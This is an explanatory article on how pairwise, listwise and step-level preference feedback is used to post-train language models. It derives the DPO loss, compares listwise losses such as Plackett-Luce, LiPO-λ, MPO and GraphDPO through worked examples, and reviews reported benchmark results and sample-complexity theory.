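# When pairwise preference training matches ranked lists and step-level rewards in language models

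## Preference pairs, ranked lists and step rewards

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which gives it wide knowledge but does not make it good at answering questions. Post-training then adjusts the same model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers, followed by training on feedback about the model's own answers.

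People can give feedback on a language model's answers in more or less detail. They can say which of two answers is better, put ten answers in order, or go through one answer line by line and mark where it goes wrong. Rankings and line-by-line marks carry more information than a single comparison, but they usually cost more to collect. Whether the extra detail produces a better model depends on the task and on which resources the trainer is short of.

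### Policy, reference model, reward model, verifier

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to receive more. The model being trained is the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training makes good responses more probable and bad ones less so. To do this, the trainer defines a *loss*, a number that falls as the model improves, and changes $\theta$ in small steps to reduce it.

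The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the network, normally taken just after supervised fine-tuning. Training uses it to limit how far the policy drifts. A policy that drifts too far starts to produce text unlike anything the source of the scores has encountered, so the scores become unreliable. It may also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

Scores come from either a reward model or a verifier. A *reward model* is a language model with a small extra output layer that gives one number for a prompt and a response, and it is trained on human comparisons. A *verifier* is an ordinary program that checks the final answer against a known one or runs tests on code. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For maths problems, they used a verifier that treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same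 answer and marks each response right or wrong. For requests that people had typed into ChatGPT, which have no single correct reply, they used a reward model.

### Four answers and a poem

Take a small maths prompt. Pens come in packs of three at 2 pounds a pack. Mia buys 12 pens and pays with a 10-pound note. How much change does she get? Suppose the policy produces four responses:

| Response | Working | Final answer | Verifier | Steps, marked one by one |
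|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs; 4 × 2 = 8; 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 | 1 | right, right, right |
| B | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs; 4 × 2 = 8; 10 − 8 = 3 | 3 | 0 | right, right, wrong |
| C | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs; 4 × 2 = 6; 10 − 6 = 2 | 2 | 1 | right, wrong, wrong |
| D | 12 × 2 = 24; 24 − 10 = 14 | 14 | 0 | wrong, debatable |

A teacher who reads the working would probably rank the four solutions A, B, C, D. The verifier gives A and C the same score, because two mistakes in C cancel out, and it places C above B. The arithmetic in D's last step is correct but uses a worthless figure, so whether the step earns a mark depends on the marking rule.

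A second example is the prompt "Write a four-line poem about rain." Readers can say which of two poems they prefer and, with some effort, can rank four. But a poem has no final answer for a verifier to check, and it is not obvious what would count as a "step" in one.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

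$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, judges should prefer A about 73% of the time. Against D, with a score of −1, the figure is about 95%. Equal scores give a coin toss. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter on the subject, points out, only the difference matters: add the same constant to every score and all the probabilities stay where they were.

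A reward model $r$ is trained on preference pairs, each with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to a prompt $x$. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the observed choices. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

A pair in this form records which response won but not by how much. If a labeller gives two responses 5 and 2 on a five-point scale, developers usually keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Meta included the gap when training Llama 2 by subtracting a margin inside the loss. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. This is only one developer's experience, but it is an early hint that finer labels are not always worth using.

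### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

The older recipe has two parts: fit a reward model to the comparisons, then use RL to find a policy that scores well on it without straying too far from the reference model. For each prompt, the second part maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for differing from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

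Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both the separate reward model and the RL. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about this objective, namely that its best policy has an explicit formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

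This takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that everything adds up to one. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, the maximum lies exactly at $\pi = \pi^*$.

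As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is identical for $y_w$ and $y_l$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for what is left of the reward. Ask that the observed choices be as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

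$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The average is over the preference pairs in the data. This is the reward-model loss with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward, and it is high when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference model does. Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality, since they also prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. $Z(x)$ also cancels for a full ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists.

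The derivation shows where the loss has its minimum if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judges' preferences and there is enough data. It shows less about what happens before training reaches that minimum. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much a given decrease in the loss raises the expected reward.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how a single pair changes the policy:

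$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Because training moves against the gradient, each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front scales the update. It is close to one when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly and close to zero when they rank it correctly by a wide margin.

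Suppose A is preferred to D. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor that weights the pair's gradient is one half. If training brings the implicit rewards to 1 for A and −1 for D, the factor drops to about 0.12 and the pair has little further effect on training. If the two rewards were swapped, the factor would be about 0.88. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

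A loss that depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses can fall while both lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. Some researchers therefore add a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this on maths problems, with fresh responses sampled during training, and saw no benefit. In their runs, the chosen responses were not losing much probability to begin with.

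### Sampling, pairing and scoring are separate choices

The terms "pairwise", "listwise" and "step-level" don't fall on a single scale from less to more informative feedback, because they mix up three decisions: how many responses the policy samples for each prompt, how many of those the loss uses, and whether a score applies to the whole response or to its steps.

A method whose loss compares two responses at a time may still need many responses per prompt. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues took 25,000 openings of film reviews, sampled four continuations of each, scored them with a sentiment classifier and formed all six possible pairs, so all four responses contributed to the loss. For InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and Lambert reports that shuffling them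 into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses.

Lanchantin and colleagues kept one pair per prompt and discarded the other responses. For open-ended requests, they scored a set of responses with the reward model and took the best and the worst. For maths, they picked one correct response at random and one incorrect. They had to generate and score every response, but the loss uses only two. Some maths prompts yield no pair because the responses are all correct or all incorrect. When they trained on maths and chat together, this removed roughly half of the maths problems from each batch.

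They also tested the effect of the number of responses in the loss separately. Their GroupDPO variant pairs every correct response with every incorrect one and averages the loss over the pairs. On the pen problem it would use A over B, A over D, C over B and C over D. Preferring C over B rewards a response with two lucky errors over one with a single late slip. In their maths runs, GroupDPO did about as well as training on a single random pair. The test used one 8-billion-parameter model and a verifier that returns only right or wrong. Such a verifier doesn't distinguish between correct responses, so extra pairs may add little. A graded ranking might give a different result. GRPO, an RL method that compares each response's reward with its group's average, also trains on every sampled response but uses a different loss.

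Rewards also differ in whether they score the whole response or each step. An *outcome reward* is one score for the whole response, usually based on the final answer. On the pen problem, it gives A and C a 1, and B and D a 0. A *process reward* scores each intermediate step separately, so B gets credit for two good steps and C loses credit for two bad ones. A model that produces these step scores is called a process reward model, and the usual labels are 1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one.

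Outcome reward models can easily be mistaken for step-level ones because they often output a number at every token. Lambert explains that during training each of those tokens carries the same label, copied from the final answer. Every token of C would be labeled "correct", including the line where 4 × 2 comes to 6. Step-level scores can also be used for pairwise training. A trainer could add up the step scores of B and C, find that B scores higher, and give DPO a pair that prefers B over C, the reverse of the pair the verifier would have produced.

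### When two methods match

Preference pairs "match" a richer kind of feedback if they produce equal results, within measurement error, for an equal budget. At least three kinds of budget are relevant, and the comparison can come out differently for each.

Ranking four responses to each of ten prompts yields 60 preference pairs, and the labeller reads 40 responses. Collecting 60 separate comparisons on 60 prompts means reading 120 responses, but it covers six times as many prompts. It also yields pairs that can't be inferred from one another, whereas in a ranking, A over B and B over C imply A over C. Rankings therefore look better when methods are compared at equal reading time than at equal numbers of pairs.

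The number of sampled responses can also affect how the methods compare. Lanchantin and colleagues started from a model that solved 47.4% of Math500, a benchmark of competition problems. Online DPO, which samples new responses from the current policy at every update, raised this to 58.7%. GRPO reached 55.7% with groups of four responses, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve, all with standard errors between 1.2 and 1.4 points. Online DPO therefore matched GRPO with groups of eight, and its three-point lead over groups of four is not secure given those errors. DPO on responses sampled once, before training began, reached only 53.7%, so using fresh responses made more difference here than choosing between pairs and groups of eight.

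The third factor is compute, which is needed both to generate responses and to learn from them. DPO holds two responses in a training step, which takes less GPU memory than holding a whole group. Lanchantin and colleagues count this in favour of DPO when hardware is limited. When memory is plentiful but generation is slow and compute-intensive, discarding responses, as DPO does, wastes more than holding the whole group in memory.

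## Training on a ranked list of responses

DPO can learn from a ranking by training on the pairs it contains. A listwise method puts the whole order, or the scores used to produce it, into a single loss for the prompt. There are several such losses, and most reduce to DPO when there are only two responses. With three or more, they differ in how strongly they raise or lower each response's probability.

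Below, $s_i$ is short for $\hat r_\theta(x, y_i)$, the implicit reward of response $i$. Pushing $s_i$ up makes the response more probable.

### Plackett-Luce and a three-response example

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e^{s}$. If the judge ranks $K$ responses in the order 1 to $K$, the probability of that ranking is

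$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With two responses there is only one choice to make, so the formula becomes Bradley-Terry and the loss is the same as DPO's. The DPO paper derives this listwise form but includes no experiments with it. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) uses the same ranking model but defines the score differently.

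If a judge ranks three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0 in that order, the model gives the first choice a probability of 0.665 and the second 0.731, so the full order has probability 0.486. Treating the ranking as three separate comparisons gives probabilities of 0.731, 0.881 and 0.731, whose product is 0.471. The loss is 0.721 for the full order and 0.753 for the separate comparisons, a difference of about 4%.

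The pairwise product is smaller because separate comparisons can contradict each other. Three independent judgements might put the first response above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. At these scores, the chance of such a cycle is about 13%. Plackett-Luce excludes cycles and divides all the probability among the six possible orders.

The gradients are also similar. The all-pairs loss pushes the top response up by 0.388 and the bottom one down by the same amount. The middle response gets no net push, because its win and loss cancel. Plackett-Luce pushes the top up by 0.335, the middle up by 0.024 and the bottom down by 0.359.

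Early in training, the gap is wider with longer lists. All implicit rewards start at zero, so with eight responses, the first Plackett-Luce update pushes the top response up by 0.88 and the bottom one down by 1.72, about twice as much. The all-pairs loss pushes the top one up and the bottom one down by 3.5 each. Plackett-Luce pushes the bottom response harder because that response loses all seven choices, while the top response takes part in only one.

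### Weighting the pairs

RRHF (2023) also compares every pair in a list, but with a hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1-(s_i-s_j))$. SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) applies the same kind of loss to single pairs. The gradient of a hinge loss has constant size until the better response's score leads by 1, and is zero after that. If three responses, from best to worst, score 2, 1 and 0, the gradient is zero because every gap is at least 1.

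These losses use only the order. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, point out that they therefore treat a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their own method, LiPO-λ, takes the all-pairs DPO loss and multiplies each pair by a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

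Here $\psi_i$ is response $i$'s quality label, between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is its position in the list sorted by the policy's current scores. The first factor grows with the difference in quality between the two responses. For the top and bottom responses, it is about fifty times larger in the first list above than in the second. The second factor gives more weight to pairs that involve the top positions. Because the positions depend on the whole list, the weight of one pair can change when a third response moves.

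If the labels in the three-response example are 1, 0.5 and 0, LiPO-λ pushes the middle response down, whereas Plackett-Luce pushes it up slightly. LiPO-λ gives the top-middle pair four times the weight of the middle-bottom pair, so the middle response's loss to the top response counts for more than its win over the bottom one. With two responses, the second factor in the weight is constant, and LiPO-λ reduces to DPO with each pair weighted by its gap in quality.

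### Optimizing a ranking metric

LiPO-λ's weights come from normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a metric that search-engine researchers use to judge rankings. NDCG sums $(2^{\psi_j}-1)/\log_2(1+\tau_j)$ over the list and divides by the highest total that any order could reach. A perfect order scores 1, and mistakes near the top lower the score more than mistakes near the bottom.

*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) introduces PPA, which trains on an approximation of NDCG. Exact NDCG changes only when two responses swap places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. PPA replaces sorting with a smooth version in which each response partly occupies several positions, and a temperature controls how widely it is spread. Widening the score gap between two correctly ordered responses does not change exact NDCG, but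 it always reduces the logistic losses.

They motivate the method with a case where DPO's loss misleads. Suppose three responses should rank 1, 2, 3 but have scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The average loss over all pairs is 0.662. For a single pair, a loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ means the order is correct, but here the average is below that threshold even though the second and third responses are in the wrong order. The example is sound, but the problem is not specific to pairwise losses. Plackett-Luce gives these scores a loss of 1.746, which is also below its value for three equal scores, 1.792. Any smooth loss that sums several comparisons can fall below its equal-score value even when one comparison is wrong.

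Zhao and colleagues also found that performance tended to fall as the approximation came closer to true NDCG. They suggest that a closer approximation has more regions with no gradient and forces the model to separate good responses of nearly equal quality. Because PPA works best with a loose approximation of NDCG, its results are only weak evidence that NDCG is the right thing to optimize.

### Choices, sets and graphs

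A full ranking may be more than a judge can reliably provide. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, ask for only the best response, or the best $k$ in order, and borrow models that economists use for shoppers' choices. One of these, the multinomial logit, amounts to Plackett-Luce stopped after $k$ choices. The other, a Mallows model, assumes that a judge's errors depend on how the responses rank and not on how far apart their scores are. For a single best response $w$, its loss is

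$$-\log \phi(x) \sum_{i \neq w} \sigma(s_i - s_w),$$

where $\phi(x)$, between 0 and 1, measures how much judgements vary on the prompt. The sum is a smoothed count of the responses that the policy wrongly places above the winner. Its gradient is largest when two scores are equal and fades as they move apart in either direction. DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong, and if the label is the mistake, that push is harmful. The Mallows loss largely leaves such pairs alone, even when there are only two responses.

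Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) needs just a division into good and bad responses. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, maximize the share of the total weight that belongs to the preferred set $Y^+$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in Y^+} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

MPO is the same as DPO when the preferred and rejected sets each contain one response. When scores are available, MPO puts responses that score above the list's average in the preferred set and the rest in the rejected set. A weighted version, W-MPO, gives more influence to responses whose scores are far from that average.

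GraphDPO, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, represents the ranking as a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it beats. Tied responses have no arrow between them. Each response $i$ that beats at least one other contributes

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j:\, i \succ j} e^{s_j}},$$

and the loss is the average of these terms. On a strict ranking, this is the Plackett-Luce loss divided by the number of choices. With two responses, it is DPO.

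MPO and GraphDPO behave differently when several responses are correct. On the pen problem, only A and C reach the right answer. Suppose A scores 1, C scores −1, and B and D score 0. MPO pushes A up by 0.35 and C by only 0.05, because one high-scoring correct response can be enough for the whole correct set. GraphDPO pushes A up by 0.21 and C by 0.42, because C must itself score higher than the wrong answers. This should help preserve a variety of correct solutions, though here it mostly rewards C's lucky errors.

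The table sets out what each loss does to scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the correct order.

| Loss | Top | Middle | Bottom | With two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | +0.335 | +0.024 | −0.359 | DPO |
| All pairs, logistic | +0.388 | 0 | −0.388 | DPO |
| All pairs, hinge | 0 | 0 | 0 | SLiC |
| LiPO-λ (labels 1, 0.5, 0) | +0.118 | −0.044 | −0.074 | DPO weighted by quality gap |
| MPO (top against the rest) | +0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 | DPO |
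| GraphDPO | +0.167 | +0.012 | −0.179 | DPO |
| Mallows, single best (before the prompt weight) | +0.302 | −0.197 | −0.105 | Sigmoid loss |

How a training update is divided among the responses matters more than its overall size, because adjusting the learning rate can offset a constant factor in the size.

### Head-to-head results

Most of the experiments below use either UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 instructions, or new responses to its prompts. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 requests. A strong language model judges each answer against a reference answer, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems whose answers a program can check.

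| Source | Model and data | Responses per prompt | Judge | DPO | Listwise method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Qin and colleagues | T5-large (770M), Reddit summaries | 8 | PaLM 2 | 67.1% (all pairs) | 68.3% (LiPO-λ) |
| Liu, Qin and colleagues | T5-large, Anthropic dialogues | 8 | PaLM 2 | 44.8% (all pairs) | 47.9% (LiPO-λ) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 8 | GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval | 59.6% (all pairs) | 61.3% (PPA) |
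| Gupta and colleagues | Llama 3 8B base, UltraFeedback | 4 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 16.9% | 18.4% (MPO) |
| Tang and Feng | Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback prompts | 5 | GPT-4.1-mini on AlpacaEval 2 | 40.2% raw, 41.2% length-controlled | 53.0% raw, 42.0% length-controlled (Mallows, top 2) |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 8 | Exact match | 87.1% (one pair) | 92.4% (GraphDPO) |

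The Plackett-Luce loss uses the full order but has shown little benefit from it. In the LiPO experiments, it and all-pairs DPO both scored 67.1% on Reddit summaries, and it scored 1.5 points lower on dialogues. The three-response example would lead us to expect similar results, since the two losses push in nearly the same directions.

LiPO-λ did better. The comparison was fair on data, because every method trained on the same eight responses and DPO used all their pairs. Tuning was less thorough, since all methods ran with $\beta = 0.05$, which may suit some better than others. The same reward model was used to label the data and choose the checkpoint to evaluate. When PaLM 2, which had no part in training, judged the outputs, LiPO-λ led by 1.2 points on summaries, where the 95% intervals overlap, and by 3.1 points on dialogues. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the leads were 1.4 and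 1.0 points.

Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summaries as the best 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO's and 16% for Plackett-Luce's. For dialogues, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. Liu, Qin and colleagues also trained on human rankings of three responses, and LiPO-λ led DPO by 27.1% to 25.5%, a difference of only two or three answers on the 155 test prompts.

Most of the methods in these experiments did better with lists of more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ improved steadily as the lists grew. Zhao and colleagues report a similar pattern for PPA, which began to outperform the methods it was compared with once lists had more than four responses.

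The PPA comparison is the most careful on tuning because it searched over $\beta$ for each method, though PPA also had a temperature to adjust. On Llama 3.1 8B, PPA led all-pairs DPO by 1.7 points and LiPO-λ by 0.9. Human raters preferred PPA to DPO in 55% of comparisons and to LiPO-λ in 54%. With 300 comparisons spread over three match-ups, or roughly 100 each, neither result is distinguishable from an even split.

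*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024), an earlier version of this work, separates the effect of having more responses from the effect of a listwise loss. It trained Mistral 7B on lists of eight responses and measured win rates on AlpacaEval. DPO on only the best and worst responses reached 74.8%, all-pairs DPO reached 82.8%, and DPO that paired the best response with each of the other seven reached 86.7%. The listwise NDCG loss reached 87.5%, so a pairwise loss that used the whole list achieved nearly all of the 13-point gain. With the smaller Qwen2 0.5B, however, all-pairs DPO scored slightly below single-pair DPO on AlpacaEval.

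Gupta and colleagues report much larger gains for MPO when the policy generates its own responses. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, MPO scored 49.0% on the length-controlled measure and DPO scored 40.3%. But they copied the DPO figure from an earlier paper and generated fresh responses for MPO, so the gap also reflects different training data. In the offline experiment, where they ran DPO themselves, MPO led by 1.5 points on Llama and 1.8 on Mistral. A version of MPO with only the best response in the preferred set scored below DPO on Mistral. In other tests, MPO with a quarter of the training data beat DPO with half of it, and MPO led at every checkpoint when both had the same training time.

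Tang and Feng's ranked-choice results depend on whether win rates are corrected for length. On Llama 3, their best method beat DPO by 12.8 points in raw win rate but by only 0.7 points after correcting for length, so much of the raw gain seems to come with longer answers. Changing the loss, rather than using lists, accounts for most of that gain, since the Mallows loss on plain pairs already scored 48.7%, 8.5 points above DPO. On the length-controlled measure, DPO led by 58.0% to 55.6% on Gemma 2 9B and trailed by 6 points on Mistral 7B.

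The all-pairs baseline used every pair implied by the same top-2 rankings, yet scored below ordinary DPO, at 38.5% raw and 33.0% length-controlled. This is the opposite of what happened with Mistral in the NDCG experiments. The reason may be that pairs from a top-2 ranking always favour the same two responses, or that the settings were poorly suited to all-pairs training.

GraphDPO has the largest lead on tasks with checkable answers. DPO drew its pair from the same eight responses, and GraphDPO beat it by 5.4 points on GSM8K, 4.7 on MATH-500 and 4.6 on APPS, a set of programming problems. All methods used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. GraphDPO's $\beta$ ranged from 0.002 to 0.5 across the three benchmarks, so a baseline that used the same value could have been far from its best.

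With two responses, GraphDPO's preference loss is plain DPO that skips ties, but it scored 88.8%, compared with 87.1% for a DPO baseline with eight responses to choose from. Some of GraphDPO's advantage must therefore come from something other than longer lists, perhaps the KL penalty in its full objective or variation between runs. Its score rose to 92.0% with four responses and 92.4% with eight. PRO, trained in the same pipeline, scored 86.7% with two responses, 88.3% with four and 88.7% with eight. Both methods got most of their gain from longer lists by four responses.

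GraphDPO's results also conflict with the GroupDPO experiment on maths, where the extra pairs brought no gain. Both methods used a verifier that marks answers only as right or wrong. GraphDPO puts all the wrong answers into one shared denominator, whereas GroupDPO averages separate comparisons. It is unclear whether that difference explains the results, because the base models and training set-ups also differed.

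### Ties, lower ranks and unreliable scores

If a verifier marks three of eight responses correct, 15 of the 28 pairs contain one correct and one incorrect response, and the other 13 are ties. A Plackett-Luce loss needs a strict order, so the training code has to order tied responses arbitrarily, and the policy learns to prefer some correct answers to others. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute much of GraphDPO's 3.6-point lead over PRO on GSM8K to avoiding this problem. They criticize LiPO for the same problem, but with less justification, because LiPO-λ sums only over pairs with different labels, so a tie contributes nothing to its loss.

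Partial credit can give a graph more than two levels. On APPS, programs are ranked by the share of tests they pass. In one case, two of eight programs passed every test, three passed 60% and three passed none, which gives 21 comparisons across three levels. GraphDPO doesn't rank programs with the same pass rate against each other, though they may fail different tests. When the untrained policy wrote eight programs per problem, only 18% of problems produced three or more levels. More than half produced no comparisons because all eight programs had the same pass rate.

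Plackett-Luce is particularly weak at the bottom of a list. Its first updates push hardest on the last response, although a judge may have little reason to rank one poor answer below another. Tang and Feng varied the depth of the ranking with five responses per prompt. Their Mallows loss scored 51.2% with only the best response marked, 53.0% with the top two in order, 52.6% with three and 51.1% with four. These differences are within the margin of error and give no sign that ordering the lower ranks helps. Tang and Feng suspect that judges find the lower ranks harder to order, which adds noise.

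Methods that use scores as well as order have a further risk, because a wrong score can distort training even when the order is right. If a reward model mistakenly gives a poor answer a score of 0.99, LiPO-λ gives that answer's pairs some of the largest weights in the list. MPO rejects responses that score below the mean, so one inflated score can move decent responses into the rejected set. For example, if the scores are 10, 6, 6 and 5 and the 10 is inflated, the mean is 6.75 and both responses that scored 6 are rejected. In PPA, replacing the exponential gain with the plain label changed the results little, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that getting the order right is what matters.

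Distributionally robust training plans for bad labels in advance. In place of the average loss on the observed rankings, it minimizes the worst average loss over a range of label distributions close to the observed one. In a simple version, an adversary may replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rankings with any others. The loss for one list is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{observed order}) + \varepsilon \max_{\text{orders}} \mathcal{L}(\text{order}).$$

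Under the Plackett-Luce model, the least probable order is always the policy's current ranking in reverse. The program can therefore find it by sorting the scores, without checking all 40,320 possible orders of eight responses.

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the reversed order has probability 0.024 and a loss of 3.72. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the robust loss is 1.02, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary loss, and the upward push on the top response falls from 0.335 to 0.162. With two responses, ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap between their scores for as long as training continues, while the robust version stops at $\log 9$, or about 2.2. This limits how much the policy can learn from any ranking, whether correct or wrong. The robust loss offers little protection against consistent errors. If a reward model always favours longer answers, most of its rankings contain the same mistake, and the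 robust loss still teaches the policy to write longer answers.

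## What a ranking tells the learner beyond its pairs

A ranking of $K$ responses can be split into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs without losing data, because the ranking can be rebuilt from them. But according to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots from rankings, a learner loses the ranking's joint structure when it treats the pairs as separate comparisons. Mathematicians have worked out how large this loss is, and how a ranking compares with pairs that annotators judge separately.

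Most of their results assume the Plackett-Luce model. In an equivalent description of this model, the judge adds independent random noise to each response's score and sorts the responses by the noisy totals.

### Naming one winner from a larger set

*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studies a learner that must find a good item among $n$ candidates. In each query, the learner shows $k$ of them to a judge. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must find an item whose chance of beating the best one is above $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$.

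Suppose the judge names only the winner of each set. In the worst case, every method needs a number of queries of at least the order of

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The set size $k$ does not appear, so showing the judge ten items at a time is no faster, in order of growth, than showing two. If the judge instead puts the top $m$ items in order, the bound falls by a factor of $m$:

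$$\frac{n}{m\,\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that reach both bounds up to logarithmic factors.

One of these algorithms shows why $k$ cancels. It keeps a current champion, groups it with $k-1$ new items and queries that group repeatedly, replacing the champion only if a challenger clearly beats it. Covering the whole pool takes about $n/(k-1)$ groups, so larger sets mean fewer groups. But when the $k$ items are about equally good, the champion or a given challenger comes first in only about $2/k$ of the queries, and the rest give no information about which of the two is better. Each group therefore needs a number of queries proportional to $k$, which cancels the benefit of having fewer groups. If each query instead returns the top $m$ items in order, it compares more of these pairs, and the number of queries per group falls by a factor of $m$.

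Saha and Gopalan (2018) proved in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* that the same pattern holds when the goal is to order all $n$ items, except that the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(n/\delta)$.

Larger sets do help a learner that sees only the winners when one item is far better than the rest. If the best of eight items has a Plackett-Luce weight, $e^{\text{score}}$, of 1 and the others 0.01, it wins 93% of the time, and each win is evidence that it is better than all seven others. If the others have weight 0.99, it wins only 13% of the time. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, showed that in easy cases larger sets can reduce the number of samples needed by up to a factor of $k$, the set size. A maths prompt with one sound solution and seven hopeless ones might be an easy case, but a prompt with eight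 poems of similar quality would not be.

### How many independent pairs a ranking is worth

Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits. Six independent comparisons could carry six bits. Some of the bits in a ranking record the judge's noise, so the learner finds out less than 4.6 bits about quality. If all four responses are equally good, the order is random and reflects only noise.

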